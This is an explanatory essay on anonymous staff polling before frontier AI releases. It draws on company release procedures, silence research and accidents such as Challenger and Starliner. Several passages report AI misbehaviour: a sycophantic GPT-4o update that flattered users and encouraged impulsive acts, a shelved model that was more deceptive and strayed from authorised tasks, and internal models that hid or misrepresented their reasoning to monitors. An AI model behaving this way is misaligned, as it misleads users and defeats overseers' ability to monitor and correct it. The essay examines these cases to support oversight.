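# Anonymous staff polling before frontier AI models are released

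## What the proposal is and how release decisions are made now

Anonymous staff polling is a proposed step in how AI companies decide whether to release a new model. Before the decision, the company would ask researchers who know the model the same written questions, collect their answers without names, and give the combined result to the people who decide. The proposal covers frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and decisions to deploy them, either inside the company or to outside users. The worry is that a researcher who doubts a model's safety may keep quiet because a senior colleague disagrees or because the company has a launch date and customers waiting.

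At present, a few senior people decide whether to release a model after specialists have tested it and written up their findings. The tests do not always settle the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Whose judgements the decision-makers hear matters more when a release depends more on such assessments.

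### Anthropic's approval procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes periodically to assess the risks of its models and of its decisions to proceed.

Anthropic's subject experts draft the report. They describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and whether and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company then asks staff for feedback, mainly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment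 is adequate and what happens to any deployment or development plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint board members.

The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after it is made. However, both must explicitly approve the report when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

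The procedure helps a worried researcher because written criticism goes beyond the chief executive to people who can hold the chief executive to account. But Anthropic solicits criticism only of the report. A researcher could find the report honest and well argued and still think the release is a mistake, and the procedure has no step for asking anyone outside top leadership whether the model should be released. The policy also doesn't specify whom the drafters must consult, how many of those people must reply, or whether they may reply anonymously.

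A poll before every major release would also have to be scheduled separately from Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. A system card, which reports a model's tests and safety assessment, comes out with each new model. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis, but only the Risk Report must go through the sequence of feedback and approval. Between reports, the policy does not require staff comment before a launch, although the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions.

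Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine a report when it covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall level of risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company looks for people whose reputation gives them a reason to be frank. It cannot choose its own researchers that way, because they draw salaries from the company whose decision they would be judging. Anonymity is the obvious alternative for encouraging them to be frank.

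### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reviews each deployment separately. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally and some systems that only its staff use. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability or asks for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose changes.

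The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any decisions the group itself has to make. Leadership can also act without the group, which, in the framework's word, cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material, and may report concerns about the framework or breaches of it. The framework has no step for asking these employees what they think of the release.

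In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The document refers to the older framework for who decides.

These arrangements are changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had just paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after a security incident and early signs that a coming model,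 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model placed in the top cybersecurity category, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI therefore made some of the most important decisions about Astra well before any launch, and a poll held only in launch week would have come too late for them.

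Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes release decisions under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find that case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of such bodies, two in Google DeepMind and one for Google as a whole. The framework is less informative to outsiders than the other two companies' documents because it does not specify which executive makes the final decision.

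### Why a hotline is not a poll

A common reply to the proposal is that staff can already speak anonymously, and at Anthropic they can. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The anonymous channel is fairly well built. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. A complaint about the officer's conduct must reach a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating each report, protecting whoever made it from retaliation, and updating the board every quarter. In February 2026 the company also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In an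 online discussion, an employee said of an earlier version of the system that an outside firm ran the reporting site, that people could reach it from a private device, and that each report came with a random password that let the sender return to exchange messages with the investigator.

These channels are for staff who suspect a breach of the rules. An employee who thinks the company has followed every rule but is about to release a dangerous model has no breach to report. A lack of hotline reports is also hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody is worried, that worried staff are afraid to report, or that the hotline doesn't cover their concerns.

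An open request for comments, such as Anthropic's feedback round, catches a wider range of concerns. But the comments usually carry names, and they come only from people who have the time and courage to write. One forceful memo can look like the view of a whole group, while thirty people who share a mild doubt may each decide that it is not worth writing about.

In a poll, the organiser picks a group and asks everyone in it the same question. Suppose 60 researchers receive the question, 45 answer and 9 favour delay. The people deciding then know how common the doubt is and that 15 people didn't answer. This is a simple form of structured elicitation, which means collecting people's judgements by a fixed procedure, with set questions, private answers and a stated rule for combining them. A poll provides less detail than named comments, because a comment can identify the exact test that went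 wrong and its author can answer questions about it. A company that replaced its comment round with a poll would therefore lose more than it gained.

### Anonymity and probability

Companies often call a survey anonymous when it is only confidential. An answer is anonymous if nobody, including whoever runs the poll, can link it to a person. It is confidential if somebody can make the link but promises not to reveal it. A survey that employees enter through their company login is confidential at best. The difference matters most to employees who do not trust the promise, and they are the people the poll is meant to reach. Even removing names may not hide who wrote an answer. The Anthropic employee who described the reporting site acknowledged that when only one person could have known the facts in a report, little can be done beyond a firm commitment against retaliation.

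The proposal is usually to ask staff for probabilities as well as votes, because "low risk" can mean one chance in ten to one researcher and one in ten thousand to another. Asking for a number reveals the difference, provided that the event is clearly defined. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm as a single incident, to which a model materially contributes, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A poll could ask for the probability of such an incident within a year of release.

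Whether to believe the answers depends partly on whether staff are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because if someone gives a serious incident a 2% chance and it happens, that one case can't show whether the forecast was bad or just unlucky. Even a perfectly calibrated person may not help tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If serious incidents followed 5% of releases, someone could be perfectly calibrated by answering "5%" every time.

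### Where the idea came from

People who worry about AI risk have discussed versions of the idea online for some years. One commenter asked for an anonymous survey of the engineers and researchers at Anthropic, then perhaps 40 or 80 people. They would rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to stop building large models for two years, on full pay, if the chief executive asked them to and the alternative was dismissal. They would then answer again assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI were both one to three years from human-level general AI. The commenter wanted to learn whether the company could stop if it chose to. The survey was not tied to a particular release, but it shared the proposal's main features, since it would have put a set question to a defined group anonymously.

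Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited outside forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect "acceleration risk", roughly the danger that the launch would speed up the race between developers and weaken safety standards. According to the GPT-4 system card, the forecasters predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce the risk, as would quieter publicity. This is a precedent for using numerical forecasts in a release decision, but the forecasters were not staff, and OpenAI had not committed to any rule about what their forecasts would change.

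Anthropic's policy and the decision rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework do not give an anonymous staff poll a defined role in release decisions. One of these companies may well poll its staff informally, since they do not publish everything they do. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about what its models can do, which is different from asking whether to release them.

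### What a poll could be for

The most direct aim of a poll is to inform the people who decide whether to release a model. Researchers who ran the tests know things that a finished report can omit or understate, such as which result came from a rushed evaluation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. That gap appeared in the internal report. A poll would help when such knowledge is missing from the report, but only if the answers arrived before executives approved the release.

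A poll could also offset pressure to release a model. Junior researchers would not have to object alone, and an executive who already leans towards delay could cite the result to colleagues who want to release. At OpenAI, where leadership appoints the advisory panel, a poll would add the views of people leadership had not picked to advise it. But executives could also use a reassuring result to justify a release they already wanted.

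Another aim of polling is to create a record. If the company kept staff estimates with its written justification for a release, the board could check after an incident whether the company's own researchers had expected trouble. Over several releases, it could begin to check how well calibrated their estimates were. This aim conflicts with the others, because executives who expect outsiders to read the results one day have a reason to ask softer questions, and respondents who expect the same may soften their answers.

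How much any of this would add depends on how freely staff already speak. The employee who described Anthropic's reporting site did not expect to use it. They said they would post a safety concern in the relevant company chat channel, as colleagues occasionally do, and they were confident that more serious reports would be welcome there too. If most researchers at most companies could truthfully say the same, a poll would mainly confirm what executives had already heard.

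## Finding out whether concerns are being lost inside AI companies

A poll is worth running only if executives are missing something that their researchers know. A researcher's concern can fail to affect a release in three ways. The researcher may never mention it. The researcher may mention it to colleagues or a manager, but it may never reach the people who decide on the release. Or those people may hear the concern, understand it and release the model anyway.

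An anonymous poll mainly helps when staff keep concerns to themselves, because it gives people who would not speak up in a meeting a safer way to answer. It also helps when a concern is raised but doesn't reach the decision-makers, as happened with engineers' objections before the Challenger space shuttle launch in 1986, because the poll results go straight to them. But a percentage can't replace the technical argument that a manager left out. If executives have already heard a concern and rejected it, a poll mostly repeats it, though it does create a record, so they cannot later claim that nobody objected.

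Sorting real cases this way requires knowing who heard what before the decision. The public evidence is skewed toward what people wrote down, because reporters can obtain a chat message or an internal evaluation but not a doubt that somebody kept private. The best-known cases therefore involve people who spoke up, and they give little indication of how many others stayed quiet.

### Google's staff and the launch of Bard

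Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. It had first asked about 80,000 employees to try the chatbot, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. The fullest account of their reactions is a Bloomberg investigation that also ran as Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It drew on internal documents and information from 18 current and former workers.

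One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a note to an internal message group and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

These employees did raise their concerns, but accounts differ on how far up the company their judgement went. In March, members of the team that checked products against Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled it. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to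 senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited "experimental" launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be true, because a list of risks can reach executives without the reviewers' conclusion. If the senior leaders knew that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, they overruled the reviewers, and a poll would only have put the disagreement on record. If they saw only the risks, the most important judgement was lost one step below them, and a poll sent directly to them could have supplied it. Gennai also argued that Bard was a preview, and that previews don't typically go through the usual review steps. An anonymous Google source rejected that defence in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*.

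A poll would also have counted the objectors, which Google's open message group could not do. Not all of the note's 7,000 viewers objected, and Insurance Journal reported that some staff thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nobody outside Google can tell whether 5% or 60% of the testers would have delayed the launch. The testers' opinions were at least well founded, since anyone who used Bard for an hour could see it get facts wrong. It would be harder for an ordinary tester to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

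The pressure to launch came from Google's senior leaders, who had declared a "code red" by December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT. Gennai then told the reviewers that products still had to meet some standards in full, such as child safety, but that a score of 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. Safety staff said they had been told not to get in the way of the new AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

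Several Google employees objected to new rules for internal mailing lists, which the company said would reduce toxicity but they saw as policing speech. Some ethics staff also told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. If they were right, employees who were overruled on one product learned to keep quiet about the next. A poll has the same weakness, because employees who see executives ignore the first result have little reason to answer the next poll carefully, however well the company protects their anonymity.

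### The compressed tests of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big test of the original version of the company's Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted that July, three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from employees.

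A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team said he had raised the short timetable in April with executives including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

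The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that they had been "squeezed" and that this wasn't the best way to work. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, and said the company would allow more time in future.

So executives had heard the central complaint and gone ahead with the launch, with a precaution in place. A poll asking whether GPT-4o was dangerous would probably have reassured them, because the employees who complained expected the model to pass. They objected to the company treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Only a question about the testing would have revealed this objection, and the company would have had to ask it in April, when it could still move the launch date.

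The three people spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation, even though employees had already complained inside the company. Someone may be comfortable telling a manager that a schedule is too tight but afraid of being identified as the person who told a newspaper.

### Testers' unease about the sycophantic update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how it weighed staff opinion.

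Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process.

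The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Anonymity would have helped little here, because the testers spoke and the people deciding knew of their doubts. The problem was how OpenAI collected and weighed those doubts. OpenAI reported that "some" expert testers had them, but gave no number. If 2 testers out of 40 had felt uneasy, that might have been ordinary variation in taste, but 25 would have given executives a much stronger reason to wait and find out why. Asking every tester the same question before launch would have shown executives how many were uneasy.

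Counting the testers who had concerns would not have settled whether to release the update. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* lists the testers' remarks among the signs that OpenAI released it too early. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is more sympathetic to the people deciding. It says that models often seem odd during development, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong, and that the testers' impressions were being weighed alongside something like hundreds of other signals. This is a serious objection to relying on staff opinion, because if testers feel uneasy about every model, their unease doesn't help identify the bad ones. OpenAI would need to know how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine, and it could learn that only by asking the same question at every launch and keeping the answers.

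After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signs even when the metrics looked good. When a company has heard its testers' concerns and overruled them, a rule about how much weight to give their judgement fixes the problem more directly than a new way of collecting their concerns.

### When internal assessment stops a release

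Companies sometimes hold a model back. On September 28, Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

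OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. However, the reported reason was a poor test result, which gives a worried researcher something definite to show an executive. The testers who disliked the sycophantic update had only an impression. The two cases suggest that a poll would add most when researchers are worried about something the company doesn't yet measure.

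### What staff told people outside

Some evidence of hidden concern comes from employees who talked to outsiders. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described a study that the US State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small company. Gladstone's staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person at an unnamed laboratory described what the study called a lax approach to safety, caused by a desire not to slow down. Another feared that their laboratory could not contain the human-level system it expected to build soon. The study also reported that many technical staff privately thought their companies' security was too weak to stop a determined attacker from stealing models.

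Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of the people it interviewed had considered going public and expected to lose influence over later decisions if they did. The interviews are a rough precedent for a confidential poll, since people said in private what they would not say under their own names. But Gladstone published selected remarks rather than the share of interviewees who held each view, and employees may have told their managers the same things they told interviewers. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME.

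In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

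An open letter followed on June 4, calling for a "right to warn". Thirteen current and former AI company employees signed it, eleven of them from OpenAI. The four still working there withheld their names. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the signatories argued that whistleblower protections were inadequate because they covered illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them.

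The signatories wanted companies to encourage open criticism and to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risk. They also asked for an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. Until that existed, they said, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public. OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline, office hours with leaders and question sessions with the board, and that it also had to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosure. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond to Computer Weekly.

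A release poll would meet only a small part of this demand. The signatories mostly wanted to get information out of the companies, whereas a poll passes it up to managers within one. They also did not trust executives to be the only audience, so a poll whose results went only to the chief executive would not resolve their main complaint.

The argument over contracts has since moved to Google. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that DeepMind staff in London were protesting against a ban on disparaging the company, which many had accepted as a condition of employment. The ban lasts for life, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Google says it does not hold people to the ban after they leave and now gives new recruits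 different terms (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but researchers want it to amend the older agreements too. One employee told the Post that even an unenforceable clause intimidated people.

Employees who are afraid to speak publicly may still be blunt with their employer, so DeepMind's executives may well know what their staff think. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some criticised it openly there, with references to George Orwell's *1984*.

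### Doubts about models that nobody has released

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, 2026. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a misleading version of it.

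The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and noted that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

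Staff were openly debating these concerns at work, and senior figures had said similar things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Executives had not released these particular models, so they had not overruled anyone about releasing them. The complaint that executives are out of touch could mean that bad news isn't reaching them, or that they know the facts and judge them differently.

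A poll could help to separate these explanations, provided the executives wrote down their own answers before seeing everyone else's. If they and their researchers gave similar probabilities of a serious incident but disagreed about release, they would differ over how much risk to accept. If the researchers' estimates were ten times higher, the executives would have good reason to ask what they were missing. A poll would also help show how widely the two dozen sources' concerns are shared. Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story, but it is a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues.

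### Why employees keep quiet

Leaks can't show how often employees keep concerns to themselves, but organisational researchers have asked people directly. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, media and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason, mentioned by about three in ten, was fear of a bad label such as "troublemaker". A quarter thought speaking up would do no good, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

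The sample was small, and the 85% counts anyone who had stayed silent at least once in their working life, so it does not mean that 85% of concerns go unspoken. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the percentage, because anonymity addresses only some of them. It protects people from a bad label and from punishment, but it does not help someone who believes their answer won't matter.

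*Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, reports four studies of the beliefs behind employees' silence. The research began with nearly 200 interviews at a large high-technology company. In a 2007 article about it, Detert and Edmondson wrote that roughly half of the employees felt it was not safe to speak up. Many could not point to anyone who had suffered for doing so, and were following rules they had picked up over the years and rarely questioned.

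Detert and Edmondson identified five of these rules in their 2011 paper. People assumed that a boss would take criticism of a project personally, that they needed solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up would hurt their careers. In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more, even after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and workplace.

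The belief that people need solid data before speaking up matters particularly in AI, because a researcher may sense that a model is behaving strangely weeks before anyone has a test for it. Reluctance to go over a boss's head could explain why a concern goes no further than one manager. A poll avoids both problems by asking everyone for a judgement and sending the answers to the company's leaders. It may also work at a company with no history of retaliation, since people can be afraid without having seen anyone punished. None of these studies examined AI laboratories, though, where many employees could easily find another job and open argument may be more normal.

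### The claim that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent

In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, announced that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares, which are part of the pay at many AI companies.

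The survey question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, although the headlines referred to silence on safety. The 82% would include both an engineer who let a salesperson exaggerate a product's accuracy and a researcher who hid evidence that a model could help make a weapon. The question also covered only meetings. Someone who said nothing in a meeting but wrote to the head of safety that afternoon would count as silent, although the concern had reached the right person.

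The sample is a bigger problem. "AI workers" could include anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a developer adding a chatbot to a shopping site, and the percentages don't show how many respondents, if any, had worked on a frontier model. The number of respondents matters too. A result of 82% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way with 50 randomly chosen people, and about 3 points with 500. But those margins apply only to random samples. If people with a grievance were more likely to take part, a larger sample would not remove the bias. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) restricts its own survey to employees of six named AI companies and recruits through channels meant to verify where they work.

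A marketing agency also benefits from a figure that journalists will repeat. That doesn't make the result false, and the figure is close to the 85% that Milliken and her colleagues found in ordinary businesses. But the similarity weakens the headline, because it suggests that most people anywhere will admit to having kept quiet at work at some point. The survey can't support an estimate for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and it doesn't show that their executives are missing four concerns out of five.

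### How a company could check

A company can find out whether its staff's concerns are being lost more easily than outsiders can. Soon after a release decision, it could run an anonymous poll asking the researchers who worked on the model whether they had a concern they thought should have delayed the release, what kind of concern it was, and whether they told anyone who could act on it. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety assessment could then check whether each kind of concern appeared in the papers the executives received.

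If many researchers had told nobody about their concerns, the company would have a strong case for polling them before the next release. If they had told their managers but the papers the executives read left the concerns out, the company would also need to change how staff draft those papers. If the executives had read about the concerns and gone ahead, the useful reforms would be to the rules on what blocks a launch and to the board's power to intervene.

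The company should ask staff about their doubts within days of the release decision, before anyone knows how the model has turned out, because knowing the outcome changes what people remember. They tend to remember their doubts as stronger than they were if the release went badly, and to forget them if it went smoothly.

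## What anonymous surveys and lost warnings show in hazardous industries

Official investigators have examined accidents in spaceflight, oil refining and aviation, using legal powers no journalist has. Their records show who knew what before a decision, which outsiders rarely learn about an AI company. Some of the organisations involved had also surveyed their staff shortly before the accident, so we can compare what employees reported with what managers did about it.

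### The polls before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and cold made the rings stiff. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F.

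The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, recorded how Thiokol came to reverse this advice. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, challenged the engineers' reasoning. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of the roughly ten engineers in the room, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said that management had to decide, and asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers decided among themselves. Boisjoly testified that he was "never asked nor polled".

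When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. He was in effect polling the group, but only after the senior people had announced their answer. Boisjoly was listening and still disagreed, but he saw no point in saying so again.

NASA had also polled all the appropriate staff earlier that day, after high winds forced it to cancel a launch at about 12:30 p.m. Managers asked whether they could try again within 24 hours, and nobody mentioned the boosters. Thiokol's engineers did not meet to discuss the forecast until about 2:30 p.m., so the earlier answers were out of date within hours. An AI company would have to reopen a poll if an important test result arrived after the poll closed.

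A count of the engineers' views might have stopped the launch if it had reached senior officials. Reinartz had decided not to tell the shuttle programme's leaders about the dispute, and the launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had heard only that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the parties had resolved it. He told the Rogers Commission he was certain he would have taken a different view if he had known that almost all the engineers were opposed. People tend to say this after a disaster, but the commission also thought the launch might not have gone ahead if the review had reflected what most of the engineers believed.

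Private written answers would also have settled a later argument about how many engineers objected. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalled that only he and Thompson had argued at length, while two colleagues had said a few sentences and everyone else had kept quiet. Mason spoke to some of the quiet ones after the accident and, by Boisjoly's account, took their remarks as support for the launch.

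Anonymity would not have helped Boisjoly and Thompson, who had objected in front of their bosses. Their difficulty was that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, because he had no data for such cold conditions. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to show that the motor would fail. Staff would face the same difficulty if a release poll asked whether they had evidence that a model was dangerous. Asking whether the evidence of safety is good enough keeps the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model.

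The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less flattering account of the engineers in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that both engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings as normal as shuttles kept returning safely. Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather, although some of his colleagues were frustrated by the slow work on the joint. Staff polled anonymously before a warm-weather launch in 1985 might well have supported it.

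### Starliner and the feeling of being ignored

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in it. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

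In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation of the Starliner failure. The team had interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigation's findings on dissent mostly concern the return decision. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes a passage about meetings in which the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone. The investigators concluded that this impression had produced "organizational silence". One interviewee remembered colleagues asking why they should bother, since the man in charge was driving in one direction. Some also felt, as Lund had in 1986, that the burden of proof was reversed, with NASA having to show the capsule was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show it was safe.

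But the people urging caution got their way. Parts of NASA outside the programme felt ignored, and people higher up had to intervene to get more data analysed before the decision. By then NASA also had a formal procedure for dissent, introduced after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The capsule landed safely without its crew, but after a thruster failed on the way down, one more failure would have caused an accident that killed anyone aboard. Employees can therefore feel dismissed even when their organisation eventually does what they want, and polling them only on whether managers listen would not show what the organisation decided.

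The investigation is also limited as evidence of what people thought at the time, because NASA set it up in February 2025, five months after the empty capsule landed, and interviewees knew how the argument had ended. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists low survey ratings for team dynamics among the findings, but a survey during the mission would have been more useful to the people making the decision.

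The pressure had built up long before the flight. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator told staff that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had worn people down. Witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. A poll in the final week can record how tired staff are of delay, but by then many of them may want to get the launch over with. Boeing says it has since made significant changes to its culture.

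### Texas City's managers believed their survey

Starliner's investigators collected opinions after the fact, but consultants at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, collected them just before an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

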